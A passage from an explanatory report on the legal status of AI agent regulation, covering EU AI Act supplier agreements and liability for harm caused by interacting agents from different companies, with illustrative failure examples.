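|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Binding | In application |
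| AI Act, duty to disclose that people are dealing with an AI | Binding | In application since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-3 | Voluntary | Drafts |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance | Draft |
| AEPD document on agents | Guidance on binding law | Published |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Published |
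| NIST's initiative | Development of standards and guidance | Under way |

### When the agents come from different companies

The provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaches of this rule by "providers and operators", which may not cover a company that supplies only a tool.

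The rule assumes that the provider knows its suppliers beforehand. Nannini and colleagues point out that, during a run, an agent may choose a tool from a directory that nobody considered in the original assessment. The same problem arises if the orchestrator uses an unfamiliar scoring agent for one credit check. A provider can avoid this by restricting the orchestrator to suppliers with signed agreements, but this would rule out the open market for agents that Tomašev and colleagues imagine.

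The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It makes producers liable without proof of fault. Suppose one company's sales agent reports that a lamp is unsafe in bathrooms, another company's orchestrator leaves out the warning, and a buyer gets an electric shock. If both companies are liable, the buyer can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then have to divide the cost between them. Nannini and colleagues expect courts to treat a breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as strong evidence of a defect.

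The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the $165 the shop lost when its pricing agent misread a discount. To recover that money, the shop would have to rely on contracts with the suppliers and on national law. The EU formally withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, so the rules for such claims still differ among its member states.
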